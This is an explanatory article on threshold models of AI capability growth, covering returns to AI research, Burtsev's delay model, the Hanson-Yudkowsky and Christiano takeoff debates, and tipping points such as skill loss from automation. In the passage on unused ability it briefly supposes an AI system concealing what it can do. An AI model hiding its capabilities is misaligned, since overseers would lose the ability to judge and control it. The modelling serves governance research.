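# Threshold models of AI capability growth and how they test for sudden jumps in risk

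## What threshold models are and what counts as a sudden jump in risk

A threshold model of AI capability growth uses equations or a simulation to describe how AI performance, the extent of AI use, and the amount of danger society's safeguards can handle change over time. It is used to find the points at which a small change in one of these produces a large or irreversible change in another. Interest in such models comes from concern about the pace of AI progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months, and that capabilities could then grow far too fast for society to keep up. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to judge by intuition whether a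 particular rule would prevent such an outcome, because the answer depends on several quantities that change at once.

"Capability" means how well AI systems perform a stated set of tasks. Most models treat it as a single number, which is a considerable simplification. Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to weigh, in one number, systems that do the same work more cheaply against systems that do work no earlier system could. Most of the models date from 2025 and 2026, and few researchers have checked them against data, so a result is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

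### Quantities and rules of change

A dynamical model is a set of quantities, each with a rule for how fast it changes given the current values of the quantities. Together, those values are the model's state. The starting state and the rules determine everything that follows, except for any randomness the modeller includes.

Under the simplest rule, capability grows in proportion to its current level. If C is capability and g is a constant rate, then dC/dt = gC, and C doubles in a fixed time of about 0.69/g. This growth is exponential, and some measurements of AI look similar. The research organisation METR tracks how long the tasks that AI systems can complete would take a skilled human. According to Chan and colleagues, that length doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Over 21 months, the older rate gives an eightfold rise and the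 newer one a 128-fold rise.

Exponential growth feeds on itself, but other systems return to a resting value after a disturbance. Suppose a company's security staff normally have a list of 100 unrepaired software flaws, and a new AI tool finds 400 more in a week. If the staff work harder when the list is longer, so that the excess halves every month, the list falls from 500 to 300, then 200, then 150. The rule is dx/dt = −k(x − x\*), where x is the length of the list, x\* is its resting value of 100, and k sets how quickly the excess shrinks.

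A threshold model usually contains both kinds of rule, and its interesting behaviour comes from how they work against each other. If the tool finds more flaws every month and the staff's capacity stays the same, the resting value rises. In some systems, a large enough push moves the system to a different resting state, and it does not return to the old one when the push is removed.

### Three things called a threshold

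People use the word "threshold" for a level at which the pattern of growth changes, a level at which some danger becomes possible, and a level at which a rule applies. These levels can differ, but people often shift from one meaning to another when arguing about AI.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear fission as its model case of how a small, smooth change can turn decline into explosive growth. Each neutron in a lump of uranium produces, on average, some number of further neutrons, called the multiplication factor. After a thousand generations, a million neutrons shrink to about 43 if this factor is 0.99, but grow to about 21 billion if it is 1.01. Individual neutrons behave the same way in both cases, but adding a little uranium has moved the factor smoothly past one. The AI counterpart is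 the feedback by which AI research speeds up further AI research. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating that research have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

A danger can become possible without any change in the rate of growth. In a debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The first version clearly foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. He calls the corresponding level for society as a whole the "social-transformation threshold". Nobody can read such levels off a growth curve in advance. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a language model's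 average prediction error falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. GPT-3 had a similar structure to its predecessors, but at its larger size it could learn a new task from a few examples.

People choose the level at which a rule applies. Kolt and colleagues ask what level of risk should trigger intervention and how much evidence should be needed to show that AI has reached it. Regulators tend to wait for conclusive evidence, but in a fast-moving system it may arrive only after intervention has become more burdensome or less effective. The paper therefore recommends acting on partial evidence, such as interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The case for acting early is strongest where harm would spread exponentially, because the harm from delay then multiplies while the burden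 of early action often only adds up, and it is weaker for harms that stay local.

The level that triggers a safety rule must be far enough below the level of danger to leave time to act. Suppose a river town takes six hours to evacuate. If the water rises 10 centimetres an hour, the evacuation mark must be at least 60 centimetres below the top of the embankment. If the water rises 30 centimetres an hour, the same mark leaves only two hours, which is too little time to clear the town.

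### When a rise in risk is a jump

The same comparison defines a risk jump as a large rise in risk within less time than institutions need to respond. This is a working definition; the literature has no settled one. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the criteria for an AI "takeoff", the passage to overwhelmingly powerful AI, are generally ambiguous, and Chan and colleagues leave a precise test for an intelligence explosion to future work.

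To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a severe AI accident rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, and a legislature needs 18 months from the start of the rise to bring a law into force. If the rise takes two months, the law takes effect 16 months after the risk has reached its new level. If the risk instead grows at a constant percentage rate over five years, it has only doubled, to 0.2 per cent a year, when the law takes effect. The accumulated chance of an accident before the law is about 1.4 per cent with the two-month rise and about 0.2 per cent with the five-year one. Only the two-month rise counts as a jump, even though the risk reaches 1 per cent a year in both cases.

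Whether a rise in risk counts as sudden also depends on how quickly the institution responding to it can act. A company that can switch off a dangerous feature within a week has time to act during the two-month rise, but a treaty that takes eight years to negotiate comes too late even for the five-year one. The field matters as well. In computer security, AI may speed up attack and defence equally. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but, as Chan and colleagues observe, somebody still has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

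Response time includes the time it takes to notice a problem. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* gives the example of bacteria that double every hour, which take a day or two to become visible in a dish and then only hours to cover it. An institution that starts responding when the colony becomes visible has already lost most of the time it had.

The definition of a sudden jump needs a minimum level of risk as well as a ratio, because a tenfold rise from one in a billion is still negligible. A jump also doesn't require a break in any curve. Before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical, which Yudkowsky dates to one hour earlier. Progress was continuous in the sense that this precursor existed, but the precursor was no use as a warning to anyone who needed more than an hour.

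Risk can jump in three ways. First, capability can accelerate, for instance because AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. If progress becomes ten times faster, what would take a year at the present pace takes about five weeks, and safeguards planned around that year would need to be ready in the same five weeks.

Capability can also grow at a steady rate and cross a level at which some harm becomes feasible. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but a rise from 66 to 200, which is the same rate of growth, transforms society.

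The remaining route to a sudden jump is for ability to build up unused and then go into use all at once. The same essay describes a company that designs better and better products for years but has no sales department, then opens one and goes from almost no sales to millions overnight. The essay uses this example to explain why Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects AI developers to leave few such gains unused, because they want useful products and will make any easy improvement they can find. This is a good reason to doubt that ability will go unused simply because developers overlooked it, but a weaker one where something else holds the ability back, such as slow regulatory approval or an AI system that conceals what it can do, both of which Yudkowsky raises. Developers also use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could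 become automated without outsiders seeing it.

The route matters for policy because a cap on the speed of capability growth directly limits acceleration but does not affect ability that developers have built and not yet released.

### Governance targets and safe sets

A governance target is a measurable condition that policy tries to maintain. One candidate is a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which Chan and colleagues list among the requirements that governments should consider. Judging a target also requires knowing its purpose, which a model's user specifies by declaring a safe set, the states they consider acceptable. The model's equations don't determine this set, so two people can agree on every rule in the model and still draw the set differently because one of them tolerates more risk.

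In another invented case, capability and safeguards are measured on a common scale. The AI in general use is at 50 and safeguards can handle systems up to 45, so capability leads by 5 points. The model's user defines the safe set as every state in which the lead is at most 10. Capability gains 2 points a month and safeguards gain 1, so the lead reaches 10 after five months and then leaves the safe set. A governance target that limits capability growth to 1 point a month keeps the lead at 5 as long as safeguards keep improving at their present rate. If safeguards stopped improving, developers could meet the target every month while the lead still grew past 10. The reason to include a target in a model is to find out when meeting it is not enough to stay safe.

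Delay complicates this further. Suppose a speed limit takes three months to come into force. If a government decides on it when the lead is 7, the lead stops at 10. If it decides when the lead is 9, which is still inside the safe set, the lead reaches 12. So in some acceptable states it is already too late for the available policy to work, and a test that checks only whether today's state is acceptable will miss them.

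### The older dispute over gradual or abrupt progress

People argued about whether AI would arrive gradually or in a burst long before anyone tried to test governance targets. Yudkowsky debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008. Their posts and the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that all earlier progress had come from optimisers, first natural selection and then the human brain, and that the things they produced did little to improve the optimisers themselves. An AI that redesigned itself would not have this limit, he argued, and the resulting growth curve would be "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

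Hanson answered that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968 but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, without displacing anyone. Hanson accepted that growth can speed up suddenly, and said that the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate a hundredfold or more. He thought it unlikely, though worth guarding against, that one small project would outgrow the rest of the world. The debate thus conflated how fast AI would improve with how concentrated the gains would be, though evidence on one does not settle the other.

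In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made the gradual view more precise. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and so comes first, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Three years later, Yudkowsky rejected the inference, arguing that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. He also doubted Christiano's measure, because he expected world output to stay on its usual trend until the world changed abruptly.

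The yardstick is also odd because AI can improve slowly and still raise output fast. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that this can happen because AI may form a small part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. In a toy calculation, AI accounts for 1 per cent of world output at some date, its output triples every year before and after that date, and the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. The first four-year doubling of world output then ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow on Christiano's definition. If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins about four months before the four-year doubling ends, and the takeoff is fast, although neither path contains a break.

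This is why a model can make the dispute testable. Without a model, one side cites the atomic bomb and the other cites the Industrial Revolution, and there are enough precedents to support any conclusion. In the toy case, the disagreement comes down to whether AI's share of output grows nearer threefold or fourfold a year, which economists could in principle measure. More realistic models can also narrow the dispute to specific quantities. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a framework that estimates takeoff speed from how much computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 methods. That figure is very uncertain, but anyone who doubts the resulting speed can substitute a different figure and see how much the estimate changes.

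## When AI research that improves AI becomes self-amplifying

Much of the dispute over takeoff speed is about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass any human at intellectual work could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that it need not follow, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Progress accelerates only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

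### Returns to research

Economists compare the two effects with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

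Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of human researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as efficiency rises. With β at 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate. A field that relies on human researchers therefore has to keep adding them for efficiency to keep growing at the same rate.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the substitution. Let C be the computing power available for research. As efficiency rises, the same hardware can do more research work, so L = CA. The equation becomes

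dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the percentage growth rate becomes δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, this rate rises with efficiency if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r: the percentage gain in software efficiency from one per cent more cumulative research effort. Fully automated research accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which also passes 1 when λ equals β.)

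The research organisation Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of papers needed per doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

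If no work is duplicated (λ = 1), each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is 1.25, this factor is about 0.87. If the first doubling takes a month, the second takes 26 days and the eleventh about a week. Software becomes a thousand times more efficient in 5.8 months, compared with ten months at a constant pace. The doubling times add up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 months, so under the equation, infinitely many doublings would occur in that time.

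At an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. If the first again takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but Forethought points out that software would still become about 30 times better in under a year, at a time when AI could already do all AI research.

Human population growth is a historical precedent for shortening doubling times. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) note that the population took about 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, and that later doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm it, so output more than doubled when the population did. The paper adds that any such acceleration is only one part of an S-curve, because r eventually falls below 1 as the system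 approaches a physical limit.

### Adding up the feedback loops

The r condition assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption by working with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. In their baseline model, algorithmic efficiency affects the pace of further improvement in two ways. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder, and better algorithms also give researchers more capable AI to work with.

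The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises research output by 0.2 per cent. The loop through capability then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the direct effect also has a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.8. Progress accelerates on its own only if the total exceeds 1, because the percentage growth rate rises only when a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the yearly gain by more than 1 per cent. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that 1 per cent more capability raises research output by 0.35 per cent, the loop through capability strengthens to 0.7 and the total reaches 1.1.

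This can happen while human researchers are still at work, provided that their number isn't growing. Full automation is therefore not necessary for self-sustaining acceleration. It is also not sufficient, because the total can stay below 1 even when AI does all the research. The r condition is the special case in which AI does all the research and capability rises in proportion to efficiency. The direct effect is then 1 − β and the loop through capability adds λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the current total below 1, though it appears to be rising.

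Other loops run through money and hardware. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable even if nobody improves an algorithm. Davidson and colleagues distinguish software, chip design and chip production, and add up the r values of the loops involved. With a software r of 0.7 and a chip-design r of 0.5, for instance, progress would accelerate, although neither loop could achieve this alone. They also warn that the loops are not independent, because all of them are weak if extra intelligence turns out to be of little use in research. The loops also differ in speed, since developers can change software within days but a chip factory takes years to build.

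### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

The elasticities need not stay constant. AI systems doing research might produce ideas faster than the available computing power can test them, or they might lack judgement about which ideas are worth testing and have to wait for people who have it. How much a shortage matters depends on whether one input can replace another. Research can continue if ten times as much thinking makes up for a lack of experiments, but if every idea needs its own large experiment, extra thinking soon adds almost nothing.

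This is a serious problem for estimates of r that rely on past progress, because researchers made that progress while their computing power was growing rapidly. Forethought concedes that r could be substantially lower with fixed hardware, but gives reasons to expect workarounds. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power that each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models it had trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. There is little direct evidence. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experimental computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

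Some algorithms also help only at large scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms raise capability only until efficiency catches up with the computing power used for training. After that, further discoveries have no effect until developers add hardware.

A bottleneck can also make an acceleration temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps that cost 50 each, and that AI can improve only one of them. When that step becomes ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 to 55, so the same budget can train 82 per cent more models. When the step becomes ten times cheaper again, the total falls to 50.5, a further gain of only 9 per cent. More improvements to this step can't bring the total below 50. An observer who measured the feedback during the first improvement might find it above 1 and predict an explosion just before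 progress stalled. Progress also stalls when an algorithm is near a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Acceleration may also be confined to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy, and only the narrow ones need to feed back into AI research. They expect the fastest gains where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and software development, while progress might change little in messier fields. This is only partly reassuring about risk, because attacks on computer systems also depend on software skills.

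### A model with a delay

The equations so far let an improvement help with research as soon as it exists. In practice, a laboratory has to test a discovery, build it into a new model, train the model and put it to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay:

dx/dt = b · f(x(t)) · e^Φ(x(t−τ))

Here x is capability on a logarithmic scale, based on how much the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. The baseline b covers staff, budgets and computing power. The function f declines as research gets harder. The last term is the boost AI gives to research, which depends on past capability, with a delay of τ.

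To find out whether the feedback amplifies small gains, Burtsev considers a research system that has got slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. Its lead has two effects. The system now faces harder problems, which slow it down by vσξ, where v is its current speed and σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. One delay later, its better AI speeds it up by vχaξ. The gain a is how much a unit of capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing, training and deployment. Together:

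dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t−τ)

The lead grows if χa is greater than σ and shrinks if χa is smaller. Their ratio is the reproduction number, R_AI = χa/σ. When R_AI is above 1, each small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle, as with the neutrons in uranium. If a = 5, σ = 2 and χ = 0.5, R_AI is 1.25. If human reviewers then fall behind and χ drops to 0.3, R_AI falls to 0.75, even though the AI is as capable as before. The threshold is therefore not a fixed level of capability. In the simplest case, with no delay and no losses, a corresponds to λ and σ to β in Jones's equation, so R_AI equals r.

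The delay τ limits how fast the amplification can run, but it does not affect whether R_AI is above 1. However quickly a laboratory does research, its lead cannot grow at a rate above ln(R_AI)/τ. With an R_AI of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, this limit is 0.81 a year. Each cycle multiplies the lead by at most 1.5, and two cycles fit into a year, so the lead grows at most 2.25-fold in that time. A larger budget can bring the laboratory closer to this limit but not past it. If the laboratory shortens its cycle to one month, the same R_AI allows a 130-fold increase in a year.

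### What the delay model produces

Burtsev then runs the model with research that gets steadily harder as capability x rises from 0 today toward a frontier at 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8, purely for illustration. He set the baseline to agree roughly with surveys of experts, so without feedback the model reaches AGI after 24 years, in 2050. The scenarios differ only in the gain a. The peak values of R_AI in the table follow from his formula.

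| Scenario | Gain a | Peak R_AI | Years to lower level | Years to higher level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

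Even feedback that stays far below the threshold brings capability to the higher level 22 years earlier. In the scenario with a gain of 3, R_AI is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well before it reaches the lower level, and R_AI never exceeds 1.06. This still cuts the time between the two levels from 72 years to 12, though an observer would have little reason to call it an explosion. The last column is the most relevant to sudden jumps in risk. A legislature that needs 18 months to bring a law into force could do so between the two levels in every scenario except the last, where it would have less than half a year.

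These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the gain, the rate at which research gets harder and the rise in χ to produce different kinds of behaviour. He states that no direct measurements yet constrain them. The half-year delay is also only a plausible value. The fixed frontier guarantees that R_AI eventually falls below 1, but a scientific breakthrough could move the frontier outwards and start another episode of amplification. A shortage of data centres could delay the use of more capable systems without changing R_AI.

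### Laboratories that learn from each other

Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use the same tools. In Burtsev's extension of the model, a matrix K records how strongly a gain in each laboratory produces further gains there and in the others. The network's reproduction number is the spectral radius of K, the factor by which the dominant pattern of gains grows from one round to the next.

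Two laboratories can have self-amplifying research together even if neither does alone. For example, each of two identical laboratories might reproduce 0.7 of its own gains and pass on 0.4 to the other. A gain of 1 in the first laboratory then leads to gains of 0.7 there and 0.4 in the second, for a total of 1.1. In the next round, the first laboratory gains 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65 and the second gains 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.56, for a total of 1.21. The pair's total grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, which is above the threshold of 1, but a regulator that tested each laboratory separately would find only 0.7 and conclude that neither had self-amplifying research.

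Burtsev compares three hypothetical networks. Closed laboratories with strong internal feedback take 6.1 years to get from the lower capability level to the higher one. An open ecosystem takes 2.8 years, although its research effort is a fifth lower and none of its members is above the threshold alone. Blocs in a global competition, with a fifth more effort than the closed laboratories but slower exchange, reach the lower level first and then take about 4.4 years to reach the higher one. The ranking depends on numbers he picked, including a different delay for each network, so it is not evidence that openness is more dangerous in reality. The comparison does show that total research effort is a poor measure of how close a group of laboratories is to the threshold.

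### Why growth need not become infinite

Taken literally, the equation gives infinite efficiency in 7.7 months when r is 1.25. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he attributes the result to the equation's assumption that improvements compound continuously. A real feedback loop runs in rounds that each take some time, which he calls the generation time.

He argues that each round adds a finite amount to capability, however large, so capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds take place before it. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. In an early toy model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of doubling the speed of computer chips. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the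 one after that half a year, and so on, and all of them fit into four years.

If the generation time shrinks more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite at a finite date, even if every generation multiplies it by an enormous and growing factor. If the generation time shrinks slightly faster, so that the sum is finite, capability does become infinite by a finite date, even if each generation adds only a small and diminishing amount, as long as the additions have no finite total. Whether this happens therefore depends much more on how quickly the generations shorten than on how much each one adds.

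Suppose that no chip generation in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. After four years, chips are 32 times faster, and from then on their speed doubles every three months. This exponential growth is still extremely fast, but the doubling time no longer shrinks.

Whether such a floor exists in AI research is partly an empirical question. Forethought argues that the time needed to train a new model may delay an explosion without preventing it. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer can train a system ten times larger in a third of the time, then do the same with the next model. Ord accepts that training can become much shorter but expects it to reach a minimum. Some loops are already very fast, such as an AI system rewriting its scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds. But Ord expects this rewriting to stop producing improvements soon if the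 model itself stays the same.

He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while automation shortens the generation time, continue at a fast exponential rate once that time can't fall further, and level off as capability approaches a ceiling. On this view, an r above 1 indicates that doublings are getting shorter for now, but we can infer little from it about how short they will become or how far capability will rise.

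### Speed is a poor guide to the threshold

Nobody can tell from the speed of progress alone whether AI research has become self-amplifying, and this is the most important result for governance. In Burtsev's equation for a small lead, the speed v multiplies both the slowing effect and the boost, so a company that triples its research effort progresses faster but keeps the same R_AI. A company with an R_AI of 0.8 can therefore improve its systems very quickly while every small lead still fades.

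The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose R_AI has just risen to 1.1, the delay is half a year, and the growing difficulty of research would by itself erode a lead by 10 per cent a year. Burtsev's approximation for systems near the threshold gives an amplification of about 0.9 per cent a year. No benchmark could distinguish this from ordinary progress. The amplification becomes visible only later, when research speeds up or R_AI rises further.

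Automation can also suddenly speed up AI progress without self-amplification. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a developer that has just trained an AI researcher can run very many copies of it. Forethought's ballpark estimate is that this could cut the time software efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two. Whether r is above 1 determines what happens after that. Ord adds that a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even though it wouldn't change the shape of the curve.

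Whether growth is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, so the same history is exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord shows that taking logarithms cannot turn infinite growth into finite growth, so switching to a logarithmic scale can change whether growth appears to accelerate but not whether it is infinite. Infinite growth can still be misleading on some scales. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity when it reaches 100 per cent accuracy on a particular kind of task, but this does not mean its intelligence is infinite.

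A better test would measure the feedback itself. Burtsev wants estimates, over several development cycles, of how much each gain in capability raises research productivity and how much harder research has become. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also warns that such measurements cannot be conclusive, because a process that looks weak over the measured range may strengthen later, and a strong one may fade. Near the threshold, small differences in the numbers lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough. A governance target that applies only after someone proves that R_AI exceeds 1 would probably apply too late.

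### Which premises the sceptics reject

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he disputes the premise that growth would then stay fast long enough for machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He treats the history of population, which Davidson and colleagues use as an example of acceleration, as a warning. A model from 1960 extended the trend and predicted an infinite population in 2026, whereas the projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

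His best-documented reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research. This decline shows that β is positive, which every model above already assumes, but it doesn't show that r was below 1. Forethought cites estimates for the same industry in which each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing several times. Progress can accelerate even as productivity falls if the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for it, and the number of AI systems doing research would grow as efficiency improved.

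Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a good objection to unlimited growth, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous tenfold acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also point to bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and governments may restrict the use of new systems.

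He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Across chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale, because the chess and Go results are measured in Elo points. But a growth model also needs an estimate of how much a gain on any scale helps with research, which Elo ratings don't provide, so the underlying question remains open.

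Thorstad, who is sceptical of an explosion, largely agrees with the modellers on how to use evidence. He objects that a burst of rapid progress at one point in history is weak evidence about whether it will continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Ord reaches the same conclusion mathematically and adds that weak feedback today cannot rule out an explosion either. The two sides differ over what to assume while the evidence is inconclusive. Thorstad thinks that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. Forethought sees no good reason why the limits of software should lie only slightly above the first systems that can automate AI research.

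Much of this disagreement is about how far growth would go. A jump in risk requires much less than an AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A burst of rapid growth that later stalls could be enough.

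## Tipping points, irreversible change and warning signs

In Burtsev's model, small leads fade again if R_AI falls back below 1. Other changes outlast their causes. For example, if very fast AI progress damaged people's skills or the institutions that oversee AI, slowing down might not repair the damage. A governance target has to prevent such changes, so it matters which systems are prone to them and whether anyone could predict them.

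Most of the theory of tipping points comes from climate science and ecology. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) gives a definition by the climate scientist Lenton and his colleagues. They define a tipping point as the critical value of a controlling quantity, such as temperature, beyond which a tiny further push significantly changes the system's state within a given time. The definition covers both reversible and irreversible changes. Whether a change can be undone depends on the feedback that drives it.

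### How a resting state disappears

One of the simplest equations with a tipping point is

dx/dt = x² − m

In the earlier example of a company with a list of unrepaired software flaws, let x be the length of the list relative to some reference level, so that a short list has a negative x, and let m be the staff's spare capacity. A very long list in this example causes its own further growth, because emergencies keep interrupting repairs. If m is 1, the list stops changing at x = −1 and at x = 1. At x = 0.5, dx/dt is −0.75 and the list shrinks towards −1. At x = 1.1, dx/dt is 0.21 and the list grows faster and faster. So −1 is a stable resting point, while 1 is an unstable one, beyond which the list no longer recovers.

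If the company cuts spare capacity, the two points move closer together. They lie at −0.5 and 0.5 when m is 0.25 and meet at 0 when m is 0. If m is negative, x² − m is positive everywhere and the list grows from any starting length. Mathematicians call this meeting and vanishing a fold, or a saddle-node bifurcation. As m falls from 1 to 0.01, the resting value rises only from −1 to −0.1, but a further cut of 0.02 removes it. In a fuller model, some other force eventually stops the growth, and the system settles in a distant state. The threshold at R_AI = 1 is not a fold, because capability keeps growing on both sides of it and no resting state vanishes.

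The departure starts slowly. When m is −0.01, a list that starts at −1 takes about 30 time units to run away. It spends most of that time near 0, where it grows by little more than 0.01 per time unit.

### Why undoing the cause may not help

Many systems with a fold also have hysteresis, the property that undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, gives an example that involves AI. His variable z is a workforce's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. People maintain this ability by diagnosing faults, testing ideas and correcting mistakes, which he groups together as exploration, s. In his worked case,

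dz/dt = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

The first term is the ability gained through exploration, and the second is the ability that decays during routine work. AI assistance a, also between 0 and 1, replaces some exploration, so s = 0.85 − 0.6a.

Without AI, ability has a resting point of 0.95 and collapses if it falls below an unstable point at 0.05. When the level of assistance, a, is 0.5, the resting point falls to 0.71 and the unstable point rises to 0.29. The two points meet at 0.5 when a reaches about 0.58. Above that level of assistance, ability declines towards zero.

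Suppose a firm raises AI assistance (a) to 0.7 and notices the problem when ability has fallen to 0.2. Returning assistance to 0.5 does not help, even though that level used to support an ability of 0.71, because 0.2 is below the unstable point of 0.29. The firm has to cut assistance below 0.4 before ability starts to recover. If ability has fallen below 0.05, even giving up AI entirely does not restore it, and the firm has to rebuild skills directly, for instance through apprenticeships.

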